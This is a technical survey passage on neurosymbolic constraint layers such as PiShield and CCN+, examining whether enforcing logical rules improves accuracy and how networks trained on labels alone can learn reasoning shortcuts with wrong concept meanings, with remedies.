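A traffic-light detector's outputs describe the world, and the guarantee covers only the consistency of that description. Consistency has some value because a program that plans the car's movements can't act sensibly on a report that a light is both red and green. But Stoian and colleagues call PiShield "ideal for safety-critical scenarios", which doesn't follow from the theorem, because a car that mistakes a red light for a green one is dangerous even though its output complies with every rule.

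*Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* also proposes using shield layers instead of verification and testing, which is reasonable for requirements about outputs alone. But "never report a red light as green" is a requirement about images as well, and proving that a system meets it would take a formal definition of what a red light looks like. Without that definition, neither a shield layer nor a verifier can provide the proof, and developers have to rely on tests with labelled images. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* likewise states that a guarantee covers what the user intended only if the formal rules capture that intention and the model uses the symbols with their intended meaning.

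Repairing an output can also hide a useful warning. If the raw output labels a light both red and green, the network has made a mistake on that image. After the repair, the output looks like any other prediction of red or green, with nothing to show the rest of the system that it came from a contradiction. Developers can preserve the warning by having the layer report each repair along with the corrected output.

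## Does enforcing constraints make predictions more accurate?

A repaired output can satisfy every constraint and still be wrong, so enforcing constraints doesn't necessarily make predictions more accurate. Whether it does depends mostly on how the layer repairs outputs and on whether the network is trained with the layer in place.

### Repair at inference

Suppose the correct output always satisfies the rules. Then any output that breaks a rule contains at least one mistake. CCN+ and solver repair change only outputs that break a rule, so they never change a completely correct one. If accuracy means the share of outputs with every label right, adding either layer to a trained network can't lower it, and can't raise it by more than the share of outputs that broke a rule.

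Enforcing constraints can lower per-label accuracy, because a bad repair adds mistakes. Suppose the rules say that a bus is a vehicle, is not a pedestrian and never has the label Crossing. An image shows a pedestrian crossing the road. The network correctly turns on Pedestrian and Crossing and leaves Vehicle off, but it also wrongly turns on Bus, with a score of 0.51. If CCN+ processes Bus first, it keeps Bus, turns Vehicle on and turns Pedestrian and Crossing off, so one wrong label becomes four. Solver repair turns off only Bus and gets all four labels right. An order that starts with the outputs that appear in the most clauses would put Bus first here.

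The nearest allowed output can also be wrong, but its error is limited. If the raw output has k wrong labels, the correct output, which is allowed, is k changes away. The nearest allowed output is therefore at most k changes from the raw output and at most 2k from the correct one. The same argument applies to numbers if distance is the sum of the absolute changes. Correcting one variable at a time has no such limit.

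In *On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints*, Wang, He and colleagues (2023) calculate the exact gain from conditioning. They measure error by cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct output. If the rules are true, conditioning divides that probability by Z, the total probability of the allowed outputs, so the error falls by −ln Z. This reduction equals the semantic loss, which measures how much the model violates the rules. If the light in the earlier traffic-light example is really red, the probability of the correct output rises from 0.202 to 0.445, and its cross-entropy falls by 0.79, from 1.60 to 0.81.

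If a rule is sometimes false, strict conditioning gives the correct output a probability of zero in those cases, which makes the cross-entropy infinite. A softer method subtracts a fixed amount from the score of every forbidden output. Wang and colleagues prove that this can reduce the error only if the model's average probability of breaking the rule exceeds the rate at which the true outputs break it. For a rule that is false in 5% of images, the network must put more than 5% of its probability on forbidden outputs, on average, for the subtraction to help.

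### Gains from training with the layer

In the PiShield paper, Stoian and colleagues report better scores with shield layers in functional genomics and in generating tabular data. The layers were in place during training in both cases.

The genomics task is to predict the functions of yeast genes from a hierarchy of up to 499 classes. The average area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect system, rose from 0.225 for the baseline to 0.241 across eight datasets. Although the PiShield paper calls its baselines unconstrained, these figures come from an experiment by Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz in which a post-processing step, applied after training, made the baseline satisfy the hierarchy's constraints. The gain therefore doesn't measure the benefit of satisfying the constraints, since both systems did.

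An intermediate version, with C-HMCNN's layer in training but an ordinary loss, averaged 0.237, and the modified loss raised the average to 0.241. About three quarters of the improvement came with the layer. That step may reflect both training with the layer and a change in how scores are corrected, because the baseline's post-processing lowered subclass scores, whereas C-HMCNN raises the scores of general classes. These results also come from the validation sets, which Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz used to tune the network's settings, so the gain might be smaller on new data. On separate test data, C-HMCNN beat four earlier systems on 17 of 20 datasets, but those systems differ from it in more than the layer.

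The loss made more difference in an artificial task with nine classes, one of them a subclass of all the others. The average score over ten runs was 0.974 with the modified loss and 0.938 with the ordinary one, and results with the ordinary loss varied five times as much. This supports the argument in Giunchiglia's thesis that changing the layer makes no sense without changing how the network trains.

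The tabular experiments directly compare training with the layer and adding it afterwards. Stoian and colleagues trained classifiers on generated records and tested them on real ones. The classifiers' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, measures how useful the generated data are. The table gives average scores over five datasets.

| Generator | No layer | Layer at inference only | Layer in training |
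|---|---|---|---|
| WGAN | 0.463 | 0.462 | 0.483 |
| TableGAN | 0.330 | 0.328 | 0.375 |
| CTGAN | 0.517 | 0.512 | 0.516 |
| TVAE | 0.497 | 0.495 | 0.507 |
| GOGGLE | 0.344 | 0.348 | 0.409 |
| Average | 0.430 | 0.429 | 0.458 |

Adding the layer at inference made every record valid and left the data about as useful as before, even though many of the raw records broke a rule. Training with the layer raised the average by 0.028. The two weakest generators, TableGAN and GOGGLE, improved the most, while CTGAN, the strongest, did not improve.

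Stoian and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell generated records from real ones, so a lower score means more realistic data. The average F1 was 0.910 without the layer, 0.906 with the layer only at inference and 0.900 with the layer in training. Across all their measures of usefulness and realism, the differences between using the layer only at inference and not using it were mostly tiny, with the layer doing better in 17 of 30 comparisons, worse in 12 and equally well in one.

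### The NeSySy tests

In later tests, Buleshnyi and colleagues got less favourable results for layers of this kind. Their program, NeSySy, generates artificial learning tasks and the rules their answers obey, so an experimenter can make the rules stricter while keeping the rest of the setup fixed.

In the main tests, each task has ten input numbers between 0 and 1 and 15 yes-or-no outputs. NeSySy first picks a random assignment of the outputs. It then draws clauses that each join three random outputs, some of them negated, and discards any clause that the assignment violates, so the remaining clauses can always be satisfied together. The clause-to-variable ratio measures how strict the constraints are. A ratio of 2 means 30 clauses for the 15 outputs.

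A neural network, the generator, then turns random inputs into outputs. It is trained to produce varied outputs that nearly satisfy the rules. NeSySy replaces any output that still breaks a rule with the nearest allowed one. The resulting outputs become the correct answers that other networks must learn. The comparison used 5,000 examples per task, 70% of them for training.

Buleshnyi and colleagues compared four methods:

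- Base is an ordinary network that predicts each output separately and ignores the rules.
- BaseCCN+ is the same network with a CCN+ layer attached during training.
- BaseSolver is Base with exact solver repair, added only at inference.
- BaseSeq adds a second network that decides the outputs one after another, taking the earlier decisions into account. It never sees the rules.

NeSySy's results are by default averages over 25 runs, with five training seeds for each of five datasets. For this comparison, Buleshnyi and colleagues also tried three network sizes, retrained each from three random starts, and reported results for the best size for each method and task. Accuracy is the share of examples for which all 15 outputs are correct, and the table gives the change from Base in percentage points.

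| Ratio | BaseCCN+ | BaseSolver | BaseSeq | Base outputs that break a rule | BaseSeq outputs that break a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.02 | +3.86 | +7.48 | 10.46% | 1.12% |
| 3 | +0.02 | +2.90 | +6.16 | 8.68% | 0.44% |
| 4 | −1.58 | +1.60 | +3.14 | 4.04% | 0.00% |

The standard errors for BaseCCN+ are between 0.77 and 1.29 points, so none of its three results is clearly different from zero. The solver's gains at ratios 2 and 3 are several times their standard errors. These gains equal between a third and two fifths of Base's violations, which suggests that the nearest allowed output was completely right for about that share of those violations.

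BaseSeq gained most because it can avoid combinations of outputs that are allowed but wrong, as well as repair forbidden ones. It can learn which outputs occur together from its training examples, all of which obey the rules. Base can't represent these dependencies because it decides each output separately.

All three methods gained less at a ratio of 4 than at 2. Stricter rules allow fewer outputs. In 3,000 generated examples, there were about 75 different outputs at a ratio of 2 and about 15 at 4, so Base could learn most of them without help.

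More training data had a similar effect. The next table shows the changes in accuracy at a ratio of 2.

| Training examples | BaseCCN+ | BaseSolver | BaseSeq |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | +0.82 | +5.29 | +8.36 |
| 400 | +0.02 | +6.14 | +9.40 |
| 4,000 | −0.59 | +2.91 | +6.14 |
| 8,000 | −0.89 | +2.40 | +4.82 |
| 16,000 | −1.31 | +1.70 | +3.91 |

The loss of 1.31 points for BaseCCN+ is about twice its standard error, and the decline is steady from the top of the column to the bottom. (The paper describes a dataset of 20,000 examples with 70% for training, which makes 14,000, so the figure of 16,000 probably includes the validation examples.)

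For numerical outputs, Buleshnyi and colleagues tested DRL on rules about intervals. At a ratio of 2, training with DRL raised the average error by about 38% relative to Base, while solver repair lowered it by about 3%. At a ratio of 4, solver repair lowered the error by about 5%, and DRL has no result because its compilation timed out. Part of the difficulty came from rewriting the rules in the form that DRL accepts, which can make them much longer.

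Accuracy and compliance can move in opposite directions. On numerical tasks, Base's predictions came closer to the correct values as the rules became stricter, but ended up further from the allowed set.

A last group of tests used rules as distant supervision. The networks were trained only on whether a formula about hidden concepts was true, and had to predict this for new inputs. DeepProbLog, which was given the formula, did better than an ordinary network when the rules were moderately strict, and about equally well when they were very loose or very strict. Its advantage shrank as the networks got deeper. Like the tabular results, this suggests that rules help most when the model would otherwise be weak.

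### How training with a layer can lower accuracy

Every correct answer in the NeSySy tests obeys the rules, so CCN+ can't have lowered accuracy by changing outputs that were already correct. The drop must come from what the network learned with the layer attached. Buleshnyi and colleagues suspect the cause is that the layers correct one variable at a time, and they suggest that the network may be learning shortcuts.

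The pedestrian example shows how the layer can interfere with learning. Suppose the raw score for Pedestrian is 0.7. Since Bus has 0.51, the layer caps Pedestrian at 0.49. Raising the raw score to 0.8 would leave the final score at 0.49, so with an ordinary loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to Pedestrian's raw score is zero. The network learns from this image that the score for Bus is too high but learns nothing about recognizing pedestrians, whereas Base would learn both.

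The choice of loss may have contributed. CCN+ comes with its own loss, but the NeSySy paper specifies binary cross-entropy for Base and mentions no other loss for BaseCCN+, the version with the layer. If BaseCCN+ was also trained with binary cross-entropy, the test left out a part of the method that had improved results in genomics.

In theory, training with a layer should be the better choice. Wang and colleagues prove that, if the rules are true, the network that is best after conditioning has at least as low a cross-entropy as one trained without the rules and conditioned only at the end. Training through the layer minimizes the ordinary error minus the violation. This does not train the raw output to obey the rules, because the layer will remove the violations anyway. The proof applies only to the best possible network under conditioning, so it doesn't cover CCN+, which uses a different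 repair, or a network that training has left short of the optimum.

### From random clauses to real rules

NeSySy's answers favour the solver because the program created them by moving the generator's output to the nearest allowed one, which is also what BaseSolver does to its predictions. A network that reproduced the generator's raw output perfectly would therefore get every answer right after solver repair. NeSySy can avoid this overlap by discarding invalid examples instead, but Buleshnyi and colleagues tested only Base that way. Those tasks were also easier. With the smallest generator, Base got 91% of the examples right, compared with 71% when NeSySy repaired the answers.

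Real labels do not come from nearest repair. On the driving videos of ROAD-R, Giunchiglia and colleagues found that changing the fewest labels slightly lowered the average precision of all six video models, whereas weighting each label by the model's reliability on it never lowered it. Average precision depends on the ranking of the scores, so it can fall even when no completely correct output changes. The solver's gains in NeSySy are therefore weak evidence that unweighted repair will help elsewhere.

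Random clauses also differ from rules that people write. In a gene hierarchy, evidence for a specific function is evidence for the general one, so raising the general score usually makes sense. A random clause reflects no such relationship, so the output that CCN+ changes to satisfy it is no more likely than the others to be the wrong one. Layers that correct outputs in order should do worse on such rules, though NeSySy is still useful for measuring how the effect changes with strictness and the amount of data.

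The experiments tested different layers on different tasks, so the earlier gains and the later losses don't contradict each other. The genomics study used C-HMCNN, with at most about 1,700 training genes for hundreds of classes, and its score gives credit for partly correct predictions. NeSySy tested CCN+ with up to 16,000 examples for 15 outputs, and counted an answer as right only if all 15 outputs were right. In the tabular study, generated records have no individual correct answers, so a layer can improve the data as a whole without making any particular record more accurate. A fair test would train each layer with its own loss on the same real data, then compare it with both an unconstrained network and that same unconstrained network with repair added at inference.

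Buleshnyi and colleagues propose combining BaseSeq with solver repair for developers who need a guarantee, but they haven't tested the combination. If the rules are true, the repair can't lower the share of completely correct outputs. At a ratio of 2, it could raise that share by at most 1.12 points, the amount BaseSeq still loses to violations.

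## Why can a model satisfy every constraint and still get the concepts wrong?

A network can classify a red light as green for two reasons. In ROAD-R, annotators marked every concept in the training videos, so a wrong concept raises the training loss. Mistakes remain because of fog, rare objects or too few examples, but more data usually reduces them, and developers can measure them on test images with annotated concepts. Under distant supervision, the training data include only the label, such as "stop", and the loss doesn't measure whether the concepts are correct. The network can then consistently give a concept the wrong meaning and still get every label right. Marconato and colleagues note that most systems that combine a concept network with logical rules are trained on labels alone, partly because annotating concepts is expensive.

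A model takes a reasoning shortcut when it predicts labels accurately and satisfies the rules by giving its concepts the wrong meanings. Takemura and Inoue distinguish this from vacuous satisfaction, in which a network satisfies a rule by never meeting its condition, as happened in their experiment with the digit 6. A network can take a reasoning shortcut even when every rule applies to every example.

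### Why labels cannot settle the meanings

Such a model consists of two functions. The concept extractor f is the neural network, which takes an input x and returns a concept vector, meaning a value for every concept. The inference layer β applies the rules and turns the concept vector into a label. Let f* be the extractor that always returns the correct concepts, and suppose the rules are right, so that the true label of x is β(f*(x)). The model gets every label right if

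β(f(x)) = β(f*(x)) for every x that can occur in the training data.

A reasoning shortcut is an extractor f that meets this condition even though f(x) ≠ f*(x) for some of those inputs. In the terms of the earlier section on guarantees, the model is output correct but not symbol correct.

Whether shortcuts exist depends on β. Suppose β gives the same label to two different concept vectors, p and p′, and p correctly describes some training inputs. Let f copy f* everywhere except on the inputs that p describes, where f returns p′. Since β(p′) = β(p), f and f* lead to the same label for every input, so any loss that depends only on the labels is the same for both. But f misdescribes every input that p describes.

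This result is called non-identifiability, and it holds even with unlimited data, no labelling errors and a complete set of correct rules. Each new example adds the same amount to the losses of f and f*, so minimising the loss does not select f* over f. The proof assumes that the network is flexible enough to represent f. It shows only that a shortcut is available, and a particular training run may still find the correct concepts.

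If β gives every concept vector its own label, a model that gets every label right must also get every concept right. For example, with two concepts that are each 0 or 1, the label 2c₁ + c₂ has a different value for each of the four combinations, so it determines both concepts. The label "c₁ or c₂" is the same for three of the four combinations, so a model can use a shortcut and get the label right with the wrong concepts.

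### Sixty ways to read four digits

Marconato and colleagues give an example in which a network reads two handwritten digits separately, and the label must equal their sum. The training set has only two kinds of example: a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the label 5.

Any two digits that add up to 9 fit the first kind of example, so there are 10 ways to read the 4 and the 5, from 0 + 9 to 9 + 0. There are 6 ways to read the 3 and the 2, from 0 + 5 to 5 + 0. That makes 10 × 6 = 60 assignments that fit the training data perfectly, and only one of them is right. In a wrong one described by Marconato and colleagues, the network reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, which still gives sums of 9 and 5.

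Requiring the four readings to be different would leave 36 assignments. A million more images of the same two pairs would leave all 60. Adding the pair 5 + 5 = 10 forces the network to read 5 correctly, and therefore 4 as well, which leaves 6 assignments. Adding 5 + 3 = 8 then leaves only the correct one. The number of shortcuts depends on which combinations of concepts appear in the data, and more images of an existing combination don't reduce it.

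When the data include all 100 ordered pairs of digits, there are no shortcuts, because each digit also appears with itself. For tasks like this, Marconato and colleagues show that as the label error approaches zero, the concept error is at most of the order of its kth root, where k is the number of images per example. With two digits, the bound therefore allows a model that gets 1% of the sums wrong to misread something like 10% of the digits.

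The bound requires the network to read each image separately with the same digit reader. A network that processes both images together could swap them, reading "4, 5" as "5, 4", without changing any sum. For the XOR task described earlier, separate reading leaves only the shortcut that flips every bit, while joint reading allows 15 shortcuts.

### A test of CCN+

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, tested several systems on MNIST-EvenOdd, an addition task designed to encourage shortcuts. The training data cover only 16 of the 100 ordered pairs of digits, 8 with two even digits and 8 with two odd ones. The 6,720 training examples are labelled only with their sums.

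The systems included CCN+ and Logic Tensor Networks, which uses fuzzy logic, with truth values anywhere between 0 and 1, to turn rules into a training objective. The table gives averages over ten runs that used no method for preventing shortcuts. Concept collapse is the share of the ten digits that the network never predicts.

| System | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Concept collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
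| CCN+ | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| DeepProbLog | 0.08 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Semantic loss | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.79 |

With CCN+, the network got 92% of the sums right but only 3% of the digits. Guessing at random would get about 10% of the digits right, so the mistakes are systematic. A collapse of 0.73 means the network used fewer than three of the ten digits on average.

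The training pairs explain these numbers. The pairs of even digits are 0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12, each in both orders. If the network reads 0 as t, it must read 6 as 6 − t, 4 as 4 + t, 8 as 8 − t and 2 as 2 + t to get the sums right. These are all digits when t is a whole number from 0 to 5, so six readings of the even digits fit the data.

The odd pairs are 1 + 5 = 6, 3 + 7 = 10, 1 + 9 = 10 and 3 + 9 = 12. (The paper prints the third as 7 + 9 = 10, evidently a misprint.) The network can add a number s to 1 and 3 and subtract it from 5, 7 and 9, and s again has six possible values. Together, 6 × 6 = 36 assignments fit, and 35 of them are shortcuts. Takemura and colleagues found the same number with a search program, but Andolfi and Giunchiglia report 49.

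If t isn't zero, every even digit is wrong, and if s isn't zero, every odd digit is wrong. Of the 35 shortcuts, 25 therefore get all ten digits wrong, and the other 10 get half of them right. Most of the shortcuts would produce a concept accuracy close to zero.

The shortcut with t = 2 and s = 3 uses only three digits:

| Written digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
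| Network's reading | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

This assignment gets every training sum right but every digit wrong. Its collapse is 0.70, close to the averages for DeepProbLog and the semantic loss. No assignment with fewer digits can produce all the training sums, because two digits a and b can only give the evenly spaced sums 2a, a + b and 2b, and the training sums 6, 10 and 12 are not evenly spaced. The higher average collapse for CCN+ and Logic Tensor Networks therefore implies that some of their runs used fewer than three digits and got some of these sums wrong. Logic Tensor Networks got only 61% of the sums right, so part of the problem was failure to learn the task. The semantic loss comes closest to a pure shortcut, with 99% of the sums right but only 8% of the digits.

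The reading in the table gives the right sum for only 24 of the 100 ordered pairs, including the 16 in the training data. The high label accuracies must therefore come mainly from pairs like those in training. Andolfi and Giunchiglia say that their test data contain other pairs, but not which pairs they used for the label scores.

Marconato and colleagues explain that such different systems have the same weakness because they all apply the same rules, and so draw the same conclusion whenever the network is certain of its concepts. The shortcuts in which the network assigns definite values to its concepts are therefore the same for every system. Choosing CCN+ instead of DeepProbLog can change which of the 35 shortcuts the network tends to learn, but it can't remove any of them.

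### Pedestrians and red lights

In Marconato and colleagues' driving example, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and may go otherwise. The training data show only whether the car should stop. The network can classify every pedestrian as a red light and every red light as a pedestrian, because the rule treats the two identically.

Swapping is only one possible error. Three situations require a stop: a pedestrian alone, a red light alone, or both. The network can classify each situation as any of the three and still get the label right, so 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 assignments fit the labels, and 26 of them are shortcuts. One shortcut predicts a red light and no pedestrian whenever the car has to stop. More data doesn't help, because the count already assumes that the training set contains every combination of pedestrians and red lights.

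We can measure this ambiguity by counting the concept vectors each label excludes and averaging over the training data. Here "go" excludes three of the four vectors and "stop" excludes one, so if half the images are labeled "stop", the average is 2. The maximum is 3, reached when every label leaves only one possible vector. According to a theorem that Marconato and colleagues present, whenever the average is below the maximum, an extractor can have zero label loss and arbitrarily high concept loss, because it can give the correct vector a probability arbitrarily close to zero.

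In ordinary driving, nobody would notice that a network had swapped the two concepts. The error becomes dangerous if developers reuse the network in an ambulance, with a new rule that lets it pass red lights in an emergency but still requires it to stop for pedestrians.

| What is on the road | What the network reports | Ordinary car | Ambulance in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stops, correctly | Drives on, wrongly |
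| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Stops, correctly | Stops, unnecessarily |
| Both | Both | Stops, correctly | Stops, correctly |
| Neither | Neither | Goes, correctly | Goes, correctly |

In all four rows, the ambulance follows its new rule when the rule is applied to the concepts the network reports, so a shield layer enforcing the rule would change nothing.

Evidence from real driving images is harder to interpret. Andolfi and Giunchiglia trained DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, a set of dashboard-camera images with four possible actions and 21 concepts that explain them. Accuracy on the actions was 0.77, but the F1 score for the concepts was 0.08. Shortcuts could produce this gap, but so could problems with the data. Some concepts appear in fewer than 1% of the training images, and some labels contradict each other. Annotators also marked pedestrians only when they were the reason for stopping,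 so a network that correctly detected a pedestrian beside a red light could be marked wrong.

### When do constraints leave only one meaning?

Takemura and colleagues studied when a set of constraints rules out every assignment except the correct one. Their theory covers one-to-one assignments, in which no two kinds of input share a concept value. They prove that the constraints can single out the correct assignment only if exchanging any two concept values in a valid assignment breaks a constraint. Otherwise, the exchange would produce a second valid assignment. The rule about pedestrians and red lights does not meet this condition.

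A constraint can rule out swapping any two concepts and still allow a network to get all of them wrong. In Takemura and colleagues' counterexample, three outputs take the values 0, 1 and 2, and each must be one more than the previous output, with 0 following 2. A traffic light that changes from green to yellow to red and back to green has the same structure. Suppose a network classifies the colours of such lights, and the only constraint is that its labels follow this cycle. Swapping any two colours reverses the cycle, which breaks the constraint. But the network can shift every colour one place along, labelling green as yellow, yellow as red, and red as green. These labels still follow the cycle, so they satisfy the constraint even though every one is wrong.

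Constraints that connect all the concepts can still allow shortcuts. The traffic-light cycle connects all three colours, and two shortcuts remain. In the earlier example with images of the digits 0 to 3, by contrast, one constraint linked 0 with 3 and another linked 1 with 2, so the network could rearrange each pair without affecting the other pair's constraint.

No simple test is likely to work for every set of constraints, because deciding whether a set is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. One wrong assignment that satisfies the constraints is enough to prove that a set has a shortcut, and a program can check such an assignment quickly. Proving that no such assignment exists is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. Takemura and colleagues show this by converting any formula into constraints that allow a second assignment exactly when the formula has a solution. Counting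 the shortcuts is #P-complete, like the model counting behind the probabilistic layers. If developers have a list of facts they could add, each fixing the meaning of one or more concepts, choosing the fewest that remove every shortcut is NP-hard.

These are worst-case results, and small problems can be easy. Takemura and colleagues' search program took about half a second or less on each of eight benchmark tasks. But it stopped after finding 10,000 assignments, and it reached that limit on both driving tasks even when restricted to one-to-one assignments. The constraints for those two tasks came from a few artificial examples, so a full training set might leave fewer shortcuts.

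An analysis restricted to one-to-one assignments leaves out 34 of the 35 shortcuts in MNIST-EvenOdd. The one it covers adds 5 to every digit below 5 and subtracts 5 from the others. In practice, networks can learn the excluded kind. Those in Andolfi and Giunchiglia's test used about three digits each, so they had learned to merge digits.

MNIST-Half, a smaller task that Takemura and Inoue describe, shows how such an analysis can mislead. It uses the digits 0 to 4 and four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Three ways of assigning values to the digits satisfy all four sums, and only the correct one is one-to-one. A check limited to one-to-one assignments would therefore find no shortcuts, but a network could still read both 2 and 4 as 3, and 3 as 2. Takemura and colleagues' program can run either check, and developers need the broader one unless the network's design prevents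 it from merging concepts.

Takemura and colleagues list PiShield among approaches that, they argue, implicitly assume that constraints are enough to give concepts their intended meanings. This criticism fits systems that learn concepts from labels alone. It is less fair to PiShield's traffic-light detector, because the detector predicts the same things that annotators label, and the formal claim is only that its outputs comply with the requirements.

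### Does it matter if the labels are right?

Marconato and colleagues argue that shortcuts do not make a system unusable. If users need only accurate labels that comply with the rules, a model with a shortcut can work as well as one with correct concepts. A program that reads 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 still gets the correct sum of 9. Systems that enforce the rules when they make a prediction still do so even with a shortcut, because the guarantee doesn't depend on what the concepts mean.

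This is right as long as the inputs and rules match those in training. The three-digit reading of MNIST-EvenOdd gives the wrong sum for 76 of the 100 ordered pairs, so even a user who cares only about labels has to know which pairs will occur.

Swapped concepts make explanations wrong even when the car's action stays the same. If a car with the swapped concepts stops for a pedestrian, its explanation will be that there was a red light. An engineer investigating the stop would look for a fault in the wrong place. As noted earlier, concepts with the wrong meanings also make formal verification unreliable.

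Further training can spread the error. Marconato and colleagues describe adding a stop-sign concept to the network, with the rule that the car must stop at stop signs. Because stop signs and red lights both mean stop, the network may merge the new concept with one that already has the wrong meaning.

Marconato and colleagues also list shielding among the ways to reuse learned concepts. Developers can add a shield layer to a trained network and write new rules for it. Suppose they add the rule "if there is a pedestrian, stop" to the network that swaps pedestrians and red lights. The layer then guarantees that the car stops whenever the network predicts a pedestrian, which this network does when there is a red light.

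## What evidence would show that the concepts are right?

Before adding the rule "if there is a pedestrian, stop" to a trained network, a developer needs to know whether the network's "pedestrian" concept responds to pedestrians. The most direct evidence comes from test images on which people have marked the concepts. Neither label accuracy nor a shield's guarantee can show whether the concept is right.

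### Checks on a trained network

Concept accuracy can be misleading when a concept is rare. If a concept appears in 1% of images, a network can reach 99% accuracy by never predicting it, but its F1 score for that concept will be zero. Andolfi and Giunchiglia tested several versions of DeepProbLog on the driving images of BDD-OIA. The versions with the highest concept accuracy, 0.83, had F1 scores of 0.05 to 0.07, while the version with the lowest accuracy, 0.60, had the highest F1 score, 0.16.

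A network can always get one concept wrong without its average F1 revealing this. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, trained three systems to multiply handwritten digits. Two of them had concept F1 scores of 76% and 78% but never read one of the digits correctly. The confusion matrix, a table of how often the network predicts each value for each true concept, showed this error. It also distinguishes a consistent swap from scattered mistakes.

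These checks are only as reliable as the concept labels. In many BDD-OIA images where a left turn is allowed, the annotators did not mark the concepts that justify it, so a network's correct detections of those concepts are scored as errors.

Concept collapse is the share of concept values that the network never predicts. It can be measured without concept labels as long as the test images include every value. High collapse shows that the network has merged concepts, but a low value is little evidence that the concepts are right. For example, the MNIST-EvenOdd shortcut that shifts every digit by 5 has no collapse, yet it gets every digit wrong.

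Developers can also keep the network, change the rules and check whether the resulting labels are correct. The ambulance rule would expose a network that swaps pedestrians and red lights. But a new rule exposes only the errors that affect its labels. Suppose a network has learned from the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. If it reads 4 as 3 and 5 as 6, multiplication exposes the error, because 3 × 6 is 18, not 20. Multiplication would miss the error if the network read 4 as 5 and 5 as 4, because swapping the two digits changes neither their sum nor their product.

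### Counting shortcuts before training

Some of the ambiguity is measurable before anyone trains a network. Let α be a way of reading the inputs, which assigns a predicted concept vector α(g) to every true concept vector g, and let β again be the inference layer. Marconato and colleagues count the readings that give every training example its correct label:

N = Σ 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data].

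The sum runs over every α that the network's design allows, and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. One of the N readings counted is correct, and the other N − 1 are shortcuts. The formula assumes that each image determines its concepts and that the concepts determine the label. If N is 1, a network that gets every label right, with full confidence, must also have the right concepts.

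Many of the experiments on shortcuts use rsbench, a collection of tasks that includes MNIST-EvenOdd and BDD-OIA and comes with a counting program. According to Takemura and colleagues, that program lists every possible concept vector before calling a logic solver. One task has 18 concepts with three values each, or about 387 million vectors. Their own program works directly from the rules, without listing the vectors.

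A count of the assignments a network could learn can't show which one a particular network did learn, but it is useful for comparing remedies. The two sums above leave 60 possible assignments. Suppose the training data also include 4 + 2 = 6. If the network reads 2 as b, it must read 3 as 5 − b, 4 as 6 − b and 5 as 3 + b. These are all digits only when b is between 0 and 5, so 6 assignments remain. One labelled image of a 2 sets b to 2 and leaves only the correct assignment, provided the network reads every other 2 the same way.

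Takemura and colleagues give a lower limit on the number of labels needed to tell N assignments apart. A label with r possible values can separate the assignments into at most r groups, so the limit is log N / log r, rounded up. With ten digits, 60 assignments need at least two labels and 6 need at least one. Both limits can be reached here, since labelling a 4 and a 2 is enough without the extra sum.

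### More tasks, more rules

A second task can substitute for concept labels. If the network must give the right product as well as the right sum, only 4 of the 60 assignments remain possible, because the network can only get each pair of digits right or swap them. Marconato and colleagues trained networks on three pairs of digits with the sum, the product or both as labels. Concept F1 was about 0% with sums alone and between 38% and 78% with products alone. With both, it was at least 98% for all three systems.

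Extra examples of the same task help less reliably. Takemura and Inoue started with the four sums of MNIST-Half, which fix the meanings of 0 and 1 but leave three ways to read 2, 3 and 4. NeurASP, a system that trains a network through a logic solver, read 41% of the digits correctly, almost exactly the share of 0s and 1s in the test images. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 leaves only the correct assignment, yet accuracy stayed at 41%. It rose to 92% when 0 + 3 = 3 was also added, and to 99.5% with 0 + 4 = 4. DeepProbLog stayed at 0.2% throughout. Every assignment that fits the sums reads 0 and 1 correctly, so DeepProbLog's training must have failed rather than found a shortcut.

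Takemura and Inoue's own method also reached 99.5%, but its rules specify the digits. For example, one rule requires the images to show a 2 and a 3 whenever the sum is 5, which amounts to giving the network concept labels.

Takemura and colleagues wrote a program that repairs an ambiguous set of constraints. It finds a shortcut, picks a concept that the shortcut gets wrong, adds a constraint that specifies this concept's meaning, and repeats. Each of the four handwritten-digit tasks needed only one or two added constraints. BDD-OIA needed 21, one for every concept, so the existing rules saved no work.

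The program failed on two other tasks, including an artificial driving task with 21 concepts. The paper links that failure to the difficulty of finding the smallest repair, but the implementation is a more likely cause than the task. Each round fixes a new concept, and fixing all 21 leaves only the correct assignment, so the procedure as described should finish within 21 rounds.

### Changing the network or the loss

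Restricting how much of the input a network processes at once removes many shortcuts without new labels. Marconato and colleagues used a task with three bits, where the label says whether their sum is odd. If the network processes all three together, it can map each of the eight possible inputs to any of the four bit combinations with the same label, which allows 4^8 = 65,536 mappings. If one small network processes each bit separately, only the correct mapping is left, because flipping all three bits would change the label. In each of three systems, all 30 trained networks took a shortcut without this restriction, and none did with it. In MNIST-EvenOdd, however, too few digit pairs appear in training, and 36 mappings remain even when the network processes each digit separately.

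Two other remedies change the loss. A reconstruction penalty trains a second network to redraw the image from the predicted concepts and some extra variables for style, such as the slant of the handwriting. If the first network reads 1, 2, 6 and 7 all as 4, the second lacks the information to redraw the right digit, unless the style variables encode it. An entropy term rewards the first network for using all concept values equally often. Merging digits always lowers the entropy of the readings, so this term also discourages collapse.

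Neither remedy can rule out a consistent swap. In MNIST-EvenOdd, even if merging were fully prevented, a model could still learn the shortcut that shifts every digit by 5.

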